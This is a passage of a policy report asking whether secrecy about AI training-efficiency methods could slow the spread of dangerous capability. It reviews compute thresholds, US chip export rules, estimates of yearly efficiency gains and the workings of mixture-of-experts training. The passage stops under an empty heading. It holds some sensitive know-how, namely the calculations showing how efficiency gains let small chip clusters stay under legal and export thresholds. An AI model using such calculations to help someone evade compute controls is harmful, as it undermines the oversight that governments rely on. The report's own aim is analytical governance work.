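# Keeping AI training-efficiency methods secret to slow the spread of dangerous capability

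## Training compute, the controls built on it, and the case for secrecy

Training-efficiency methods let a developer build an AI model of a given capability with less computing power. They may change the model's design, the precision of its arithmetic, or the data it learns from. They matter to governments because much AI policy is based on computing power. The European Union and two US states attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of it, and the United States restricts who may buy the chips that supply it. Every efficiency method weakens these controls somewhat, because it lets a developer use a permitted or obtainable amount of computing power to do what used to take more.

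One possible response is for the companies that invent the methods to keep them secret. The states and groups that the controls aim to exclude might then take longer to reach dangerous capabilities. Whether this would work depends partly on what the controls measure.

### Counting training compute

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model works through text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and tries to predict the next one. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions slightly more accurate. The model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in this process, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts.

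A rule of thumb gives that total from two quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that process each token, and D is the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

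Efficiency methods affect this sum in different ways. Better data lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer tokens, and a sparse design, which uses only part of the model for each token, lowers N. Low-precision arithmetic makes each operation faster and cheaper but doesn't change the number of operations. It therefore lets a developer do more training with a small stock of chips, but it cannot bring a model under a legal limit counted in FLOP the way better data can.

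### Why governments control compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating compute instead of data, algorithms or finished models. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can refuse to license the sale of a chip. It is quantifiable, because anyone with the records can count operations. An algorithm has none of these properties to the same degree, and a person can memorize one and take it across a border.

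Compute is also costly. On Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chip's peak speed. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, before any spending on staff, failed runs or experiments. Few firms can make the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. A government with influence over these firms can therefore influence all their customers.

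The weak point of controls based on training compute is verification. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK arrangements all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and had no independent technical way to confirm them.

### Compute thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* text. This places the model in the class of models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also put a model in this class because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute. The European Commission's *Recital 111* text includes in the compute total the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model for use. Since 2 August 2026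 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The same recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for the threshold to be adjusted over time for algorithmic improvements, among other changes. But the Act contains no formula for adjusting it, as Ansari points out, so the Commission has to decide each time. The compute that frontier systems use has doubled about every six months, which puts more models above the threshold, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 FLOP for that reason. Efficiency gains, however, are an argument for lowering it, because a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same compute when the Act became law.

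In the United States, state laws set the compute thresholds. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. A 2023 executive order imposed a federal reporting requirement, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

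A threshold of this kind depends on developers obeying the law. Regulators can use it to identify which models deserve attention, but it does little to stop a hostile state or a criminal group from training any model.

### Chip export controls

The US pursues exclusion through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The controls began in October 2022 with limits on chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with the same processing power but slower interconnects. BIS took a year to close that gap, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. By then Chinese firms had bought large numbers of the modified chips.

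Policy in 2026 has both loosened and tightened. A BIS rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences to export chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China. Officials now review these applications case by case. Exporters must show, among other things, that they ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to ship, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The records carry the label "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*,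 2026), so the figure counts approvals rather than deliveries.

On 19 November 2026, BIS tightened the controls with a rule on remote access to chips that never enter China. A Chinese company already needed a licence to have advanced chips sent to its subsidiaries abroad, as BIS (2026) restated in guidance in May, but it could still rent time on chips that someone else owned in, say, Malaysia. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop such remote arrangements from getting round the limits on physical shipment.

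Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Data centres that share workloads over a network count as one. Operators that already supply this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is headquartered in the US. It repeals most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion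 Rule, including a control on exporting the trained parameters of AI models.

An H100 rates at about 15,800 on the BIS scale, so this limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. With methods that cut the necessary compute to a third, the same chips would produce an equally capable model in a little over four months. The operator would need no additional chips and the run would stay well under the EU threshold, so the gain would not trigger either control.

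### Who has little compute

A Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, illustrates the compute gap that chip controls help to maintain. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted cooling units in satellite images to infer how much power the buildings could use. From that and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the campus has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

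This comparison is between single sites, not countries, and Chinese developers have other sources of computing power. If all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s, which match the H100 in raw arithmetic speed, they would have nearly eleven times Horinger's capacity. So the gap depends a good deal on licensing decisions as well as on what Huawei can build.

A compute-poor actor here means one with roughly a tenth or less of the computing power of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models at a given time. Three quite different kinds of actor fit that description.

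- Laboratories in a rival state, in practice mostly Chinese ones. They have skilled engineers and money, and chips are what they lack. Even then "poor" is relative. The parent company of DeepSeek, the best-known example, owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, and CSIS cites an industry estimate that it later had 50,000 of the following generation.
- Smaller states. Some have money and no experienced laboratory; others, such as North Korea, face embargoes that cut off legal purchases altogether. Almost all depend on foreign hardware.
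- Non-state groups, such as criminal or terrorist organisations. These might rent a few hundred chips or buy a small cluster, and are unlikely to employ anyone who has trained a large model.

Ansari similarly distinguishes between commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries when asking how tamper-resistant governance hardware must be. The distinction matters at least as much for secrecy, because an intelligence service can try to steal a method, whereas a small group may have to rely on what others publish.

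### The argument for secrecy

The case for secrecy starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips has the same effective compute if its methods are ten times as efficient. Chip controls limit training compute but not efficiency. If a frontier developer publishes a more efficient method, anyone who reads about it can gain effective compute, including the laboratories that the controls target. Keeping the method private limits that gain to the developer.

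Laid out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. Efficiency methods cut the compute that a given capability needs. CSIS credits DeepSeek with a suite of improvements that did this, and researchers at US universities reproduced some of the results. How large the cuts are, and how fast they accumulate, is a matter for measurement.
2. The saving is available at the scale that compute-poor actors have. If a method pays off only in the largest training runs, a group with a few hundred chips gains nothing from learning it, and hiding it from that group achieves nothing.
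3. Frontier developers alone hold much of the know-how, and it is slow to escape. A method that any competent team would rediscover within months is barely worth guarding.
4. Firms or states can keep it that way, against departing employees, spies, suppliers with their own reasons to spread good methods, and the limits of what the law can restrain.
5. The resulting delay reduces danger. Time is useful only if someone does something with it, such as building defences, and secrecy also hides methods from outside safety researchers and regulators.

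All five premises have to hold for the same actor and the same method. If premise 4 is true only of amateurs, the argument does not apply to Chinese laboratories, even if premise 2 is true of them.

DeepSeek's record is mixed evidence for premise 3. According to CSIS, US firms had independently discovered some of the innovations that DeepSeek published in 2024 and early 2025, but had not disclosed them. This supports the first half of the premise, since frontier developers were holding unpublished methods. It counts against the second half, because a laboratory with far fewer chips found the same methods and published them. CSIS also judged that other DeepSeek innovations were new, so no American company could have kept those secret.

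## How efficiency gains are measured and how fast they erode a compute threshold

The first premise in the case for secrecy is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability. Few people dispute this, but published estimates of the rate range from about 3× to about 60× a year. A tenfold cut takes about two years at the lowest rate and about seven months at the highest.

### Compute-equivalent gain

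Researchers express the saving from a method as its compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it by comparing an old training method, A, with a new one, A′. The gain is the function f(C) for which this holds:

A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A with compute C.

"Method" here covers the model's architecture, the algorithm that adjusts its parameters, the split of compute between parameters and data, and other choices in the training recipe. If one method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some score and another needs 2.5 × 10^23, the second gives a 4× gain at a reference compute of 10^24 FLOP. The gain may differ at other amounts of compute, since some methods save more at larger scales.

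The cleanest way to measure f is to train a model with and without the method and compare how much compute each run needs to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a test of this kind by a University of Chicago team, using a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Three widely used changes together gave an efficiency gain of about 3.5×. One of them, FlashAttention, mainly speeds up training by moving less data in and out of memory, so part of that gain may come from running operations faster rather than needing fewer of them.

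Multiplying the published gains from individual methods tends to overstate what a developer would gain by adopting all of them. Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes one at a time, starting from an LSTM, an older kind of network, and the product of the individual gains was 21.7×. When they combined the changes in one model, the gain was 7.9×.

### Fewer operations, cheaper operations and cheaper use

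A report that AI has become ten times cheaper might refer to any of three changes:

- Training to a given capability takes fewer operations. This is what a compute-equivalent gain measures.
- Each operation costs less, because of better chips or lower-precision arithmetic. As noted earlier, this doesn't lower a run's FLOP count.
- Running the finished model costs less. This is inference, the use of a model after training, and it may become cheaper without any change in how much training the model needed.

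Inference prices have fallen the fastest, but they don't measure training efficiency. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, calculated that the price per token at a given benchmark score fell about 82× a year, and cites figures from the research group Epoch AI of 9×, 40× and 900× for three capability levels. But the price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses to answer, and it depends on hardware and competition as well as methods. Another study Scher cites found that the cost of completing whole benchmarks fell 5× to 10× a year. For open models alone, the decline was about 3× a year after dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

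### Estimating a yearly rate

Experiments compare particular methods, but to estimate how fast efficiency improves, researchers use records of past models. For each model, they need the release date, the training compute and some measure of capability. Developers often don't disclose the compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used a regression on about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on predicting the next token in standard texts. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss L to its parameters N and training tokens D:

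L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities, N·e^(aY) and D·e^(bY), where Y is the number of years since a reference date. The constants a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective value of each parameter and each token. Since compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b and doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years.

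Across the tested versions of this model, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8× a year, which most people round to 3×. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, or 64× down to 1.5× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study and gives roughly 2–6× a year, a far narrower range than that interval supports.

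The regression covers only pre-training, the long first phase before a developer fine-tunes the model. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is untrue. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way round the short life of benchmarks. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single scale on which every model has a capability and every benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because the benchmarks overlap, this puts an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test. They then related each model's capability, S, to its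 training compute:

S = k ln C + b

The slope k is the return to extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models from one family with the same training recipe, so that only compute differed. With k fixed, they could work out b for every other model and see how much it rose in a year, Δb. The yearly efficiency gain is then

g = e^(Δb/k)

With the central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, g is about 6. Because k is the divisor in the exponent, a small error in it changes g a great deal, and the estimate of k comes from only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The slope from LLaMA 2 gives 4× a year, and the slope from LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. The full reported range is 1× to 50×.

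They also estimated k from every model with a known compute figure. This gave about 3×, but they expected it to be too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the progress from better methods to compute.

Direct observation needs no such model. A researcher picks a capability level, finds the first model to reach it, and looks for later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The slope of a line through these points is the rate of efficiency gain. Ho, Denain and colleagues used this method in an appendix, though they thought it unreliable. Their results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×.

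Scher mainly used this method, applying it to models from 2023 to 2025 with Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median efficiency gain across capability levels was 16× a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×.

The individual results are very noisy, ranging from 2× to about 30,000×. One series begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same capability band with much less estimated compute. The gap arose because xAI had used more compute than that capability required, not because training methods had improved that much in a week. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result, so Scher removed both. The weighted figure fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, which suggests that the median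 is more robust.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 40× a year. However, this is only one pair of models, and the newer one used many more tokens at inference to get its scores because it reasons at length before answering.

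| Source | Method | Central estimate, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Regression, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Stitched benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Direct observation | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher | Direct observation, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted) | 2–30,000× across capability levels |
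| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of the literature, including later training | 10× | 2–50× |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the spread in the estimates is noise from small datasets, but the estimates also measure different things. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed for a capability that some model already has, while frontier progress is the extra capability that the best developers get from better methods. Catch-up may well be faster, because later developers know that the capability is possible and can train on the outputs of the first model to reach it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes the same possible difference as a limitation of the effective-compute concept.

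The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a threshold meant to keep a known capability out of reach, which is a reason to take Scher's higher numbers seriously even though they are rough. Secrecy could slow only part of catch-up, because a laboratory can learn from a stronger model's outputs without knowing how anyone trained that model.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, also distorts measurements of efficiency, because the student's compute figure normally excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the original training compute. Leaving out the teacher's compute makes this an efficiency gain of more than thirty times. The gain is real for developers with access to a teacher, but doesn't help a developer who has to train the first one.

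The estimates also cover different periods. The data in the 2024 regression end in 2023, before reasoning models arrived, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. These models get more from a given amount of training compute, partly by using more compute at inference. Developers have also become better at tuning models to popular benchmarks, which inflates recent scores relative to older ones. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the largest gains depend on scale, some of the measured progress comes from growing compute budgets rather than new ideas.

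One large dataset points to slower progress on some tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score a developer could attain with a given pre-training budget, using about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. On four of the six, the limits fitted to earlier models also described later ones well, while in mathematical reasoning the attainable score kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with a uniform efficiency gain of 10× a year. The simpler explanation is that efficiency has improved much faster for some capabilities than for others, although nearly saturated benchmarks might hide some progress.

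Ho's best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, seems a fair central figure for all training compute. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The critic who questioned the method still forecast a fall of about 13× over the following year at one capability level, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggested. This uncertainty also matters beyond thresholds. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that the rate of efficiency progress contributed more to the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself than all other inputs combined.

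### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a developer first reaches a dangerous capability with C₀ FLOP, and that the requirement then falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the capability needs C₀/g^t. It reaches a threshold T when

t = ln(C₀/T) / ln(g)

| Yearly gain, g | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2 years |
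| 60× | 0.56 years | 1.1 years |

The middle column covers the drop from the California and New York threshold to the EU's. A capability that first appears in a model at the higher threshold could appear in a model at the lower one seven months to two years later. By then, a cluster too small to be covered by the BIS rule on remote access could train such a model.

The formula uses the logarithm of g, so a twentyfold disagreement about the rate becomes less than a fourfold disagreement about the time. For secrecy to work, it would have to keep g lower for outsiders than for the developers who hold the methods. If the best methods improve 10× a year but outsiders' methods improve only 3×, outsiders take 1.1 years longer to reduce the compute requirement tenfold.

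The formula is less reliable when it is used to project very large efficiency gains. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that sustains 6 × 10^13 operations a second performs about 2 × 10^21 in a year. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would come within that card's reach in 4.7 years. This assumes that the gains continue at the same rate down to very small training runs, which the historical record doesn't establish. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolated a total gain of 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, but they didn't directly observe even a 10,000× gain in their data. They cautioned that they had no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models match much larger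 ones.

A threshold can also lose force without any improvement in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a developer can train a model below 10^25 FLOP and then use more compute when running it, for instance by generating many answers and choosing among them. The model may then perform at a level that would otherwise have required a larger training run, but the extra compute doesn't count toward the legal threshold, which covers only training.

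### The objection to fixed thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that compute thresholds in their current form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who then headed the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues that better data and training techniques keep changing what a given amount of compute can do, so a fixed threshold soon stops separating the risky models from the rest. Hooker adds that researchers have been poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that the laws define FLOP so loosely that developers can exploit the gaps.

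Some of Hooker's evidence is weak support for claims about thresholds in FLOP. The essay lists small models that beat far larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. These examples show that parameter count is a bad guide to capability. But training compute depends on tokens as well as parameters, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. The yearly estimates are still enough to support the broader point about erosion.

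Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and a risk index that combines several measures. A percentile of training compute alone could make the erosion worse. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the threshold rose that fast while efficiency improved 3× a year, a capability that initially required ten times the threshold compute would fall below the threshold in about 10 months, compared with 25 months if the threshold were fixed. The index avoids this problem to the extent that its measures track danger directly.

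One of the main replies from defenders of thresholds is to lower them as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limits, and notes that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without full approval from Parliament. Barnett's plan, which would ban all training above a threshold, also depends on lowering that threshold and on restricting research that would undermine it.

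Lowering the threshold as efficiency improves works in principle, but the burden on regulators grows quickly. To keep pace with gains of 10× a year, the EU would have to cut its threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP in two years. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a training run of that size costs about $140,000, which many universities and small companies can afford. Regulators would have far more models to watch, and under a ban they would also have to find and monitor much smaller clusters of chips.

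The other reply is that critics expect too much of a threshold. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for deciding which models deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability, regulators can measure it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. On this view, a threshold is a first filter, and closer evaluation determines what happens next. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that new dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models with the most compute. If so, a threshold can let regulators examine a capability early, even though models trained with less compute will match it later.

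This reply is a fairly convincing defence of reporting laws, though the link between compute and frontier capability has loosened. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute. A threshold used as a filter still works in that case, as long as both models exceed it. The reply is much weaker as a defence of controls meant to exclude someone, because an actor outside the law can still build a comparable model once the compute requirement has fallen far enough.

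## Sparse mixture-of-experts training

Most large language models now use a sparse design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. The efficiency gain is much smaller than that ratio suggests, but it is still three to seven times in recent measurements.

### How a sparse layer works

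Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates the vectors in two steps. An attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token in a layer goes through the same feed-forward network. A sparse model has many of these networks, called experts, in a layer and sends each token through only a few.

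For a token with vector x, a layer with E experts works like this:

1. A router, which is a small matrix of parameters, multiplies x to produce one raw score per expert.
2. A function such as softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights, p₁ to p_E.
3. The layer selects the K experts with the highest weights and runs only those.
4. It multiplies each selected expert's output by that expert's weight and adds up the results.

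As a formula, with F_i for expert i:

y = Σ p_i(x) · F_i(x), summed over the K selected experts

Training adjusts the router along with the experts, so nobody has to decide which expert handles what. The computation per token depends on K, the number of experts used for each token, while the number of stored parameters depends on E, the total number of experts. A developer can raise E without raising K. The parameters that process a given token are called active parameters, and their number is N in the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute and D is the number of training tokens.

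Developers have moved toward more and smaller experts. *MoRE* (2026) lists published designs including Mixtral 8x22B (2024), which has 8 experts per layer and runs 2 for each token, and Llama 4 Maverick (2025), which has 128 experts half as wide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 even narrower experts and runs 6. Smaller experts let the model match its computation more closely to the token, because there are about 4 trillion ways to choose 6 experts from 384 but only 28 ways to choose 2 from 8.

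DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has one shared expert in each layer, which processes every token. This expert can learn what all tokens need, so the other experts don't each have to learn it. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested different proportions of shared experts and found that a single one is usually best in large runs.

### Load balancing

The formula allows the router to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get the most training, improve fastest and receive even more tokens, while the rest learn very little. This imbalance also wastes hardware, because the experts sit on different chips and the layer can't finish until the busiest chip does.

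The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven loads that developers add to the quantity that training minimises. A common version multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average router weight and adds up the products. A penalty strong enough to even out the loads can make the model worse at predicting text, because training then has two objectives.

A newer method balances the load mostly without a penalty. Each expert i has a bias, φ_i, which the layer adds to the expert's score only when selecting:

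selection score = s_i(x) + φ_i

After each training step, the algorithm raises the bias of underused experts and lowers the bias of overused ones. The final sum still uses the original scores, so the bias affects which experts run but not how much weight their outputs get. DeepSeek (2026) used this method for V4-Pro, along with a very small penalty against extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text.

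Even with the method published, getting it to work takes some skill. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, an Amazon study, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) started from the bias method and found that stable training required several changes, including adding a controlled amount of randomness so that experts just below the cut-off are sometimes selected.

DeepSeek's V4 training runs also suffered sudden jumps in the loss. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. One fix chooses experts using the model's parameters from some steps earlier, which breaks the feedback between the router and the rest of the network. This adds about 20% to training time while it is active, so the system turns it on only after a jump. The other fix limits the size of certain values inside the experts. DeepSeek published both fixes, though it said it did not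 fully understand why either one works.

### Traffic between chips

A model with over a trillion parameters doesn't fit on one chip, so developers place different experts on different chips. At every layer, each token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Since any chip may need to send tokens to any other, engineers call this all-to-all communication.

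In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sending a token to one expert and back takes three bytes for each of the 7,168 numbers in the token's vector, or about 21.5 kilobytes. Each token goes to six experts in each of 61 layers, so if all the experts are on other chips, the prediction half of training alone moves nearly 8 megabytes per token.

Chips in the same server can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second over Nvidia's NVLink, but links between servers carry only about 100, according to *DisagMoE* (2026). The study found that all-to-all communication took 22% of training time on one server and nearly 78% when the experts were spread over eight servers. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a share of up to 60% for designs like DeepSeek-V3 before optimisation. The interconnect limits in the first US chip controls were therefore a particular obstacle to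 sparse training.

Good software can remove much of this obstacle by moving data and computing at the same time. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While the chips compute one wave, they send the tokens for the next and return the results of the last. Whether this hides the communication completely depends on the ratio of computation to data. For each token and expert, V4-Pro performs 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the length of the token vector and d is the width of the expert:

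6hd / 3h = 2d = 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 operations per byte

A link of 100 gigabytes a second can therefore keep up with about 610 trillion operations a second. An H100 performs about 400 trillion at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, so even the slower links between servers could be fast enough. DeepSeek tested the scheme on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and released its code for the Nvidia version.

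### Why the gain is not 33×

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would have needed about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train on the same number of tokens, 33 times as much as the sparse model. But it would also have performed better, because it would have applied all its parameters to every token, so the fair comparison is with a smaller dense model that performs as well as the sparse one.

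Tian and colleagues, at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, use the term "efficiency leverage" for the compute-equivalent gain of a sparse design over a dense one. To measure it, they trained more than 300 models, most of them small, changing one feature of the design at a time and setting the learning rate and batch size to suit each compute budget. The gain depended mainly on the proportion of experts that run for each token, and was larger when that proportion was smaller. It also grew with training compute. For a design that runs about 3% of its experts, their fitted formula implies that the gain is multiplied by about 1.6 with each hundredfold increase in compute.

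They then tested the formula's prediction on a larger pair of models. The sparse one, Ling-mini-beta, had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and the dense one had 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks against 44.0 for the dense one. The gain was therefore about 7×, although the sparse model had more than 20 times as many total parameters as active ones. The sparse model did worse on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, where it scored 35.7 against 48.0 for the dense one.

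Gundlach and colleagues used a lower estimate of 2× in their account of progress up to 2023. They took it from earlier studies rather than their own experiments because sparse models are hard to train well at the tiny scales they worked with. They described the evidence as uncertain and noted that newer designs might do better.

Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) made a more recent controlled comparison in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*. They trained dense models, ordinary sparse models and a new design of their own at four sizes, with up to about a billion active parameters. They then fitted curves to the losses to estimate how much compute the dense and ordinary sparse models would need to match the new design. At the largest size, the dense model needed 4.1 times as much and the ordinary sparse model 1.22 times as much. The ratio of these two figures implies that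 the dense model needed about 3.4 times as much compute as the ordinary sparse one.

| Source | Basis of the estimate | Experts run per token | Gain over dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Earlier studies | Varies | Up to 2× |
| Chu and colleagues | Fitted loss curves, up to 1 billion active parameters | 3 of 24 | About 3.4× |
| Tian and colleagues | One trained pair, 0.85 billion active parameters | 12 of 384, plus 1 shared | About 7× |

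The higher estimates come from sparser designs, which fits Tian and colleagues' main finding. Differences in method also affect the estimates. In 2022, Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage of sparse models shrinks beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues think this is because every model in that study trained on the same amount of data. For a given compute budget, a sparse model does best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than a dense one, so a fixed dataset leaves it undertrained. Tian and colleagues also disagree with a 2024 study that found gains above 10×, partly because it used the same training settings at every scale.

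A range of 3× to 7× seems reasonable for current designs, though neither of the two recent comparisons involved a model anywhere near the size of V4-Pro. If that range holds, a dense model would have needed between 3 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP to match V4-Pro's pre-training. The rule of thumb puts the sparse run at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, while the equivalent dense run would have been well over it. V4-Pro's legal total is probably higher, since the rule of thumb leaves out some of the compute used for attention, and the EU also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data.

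### Chip time and memory

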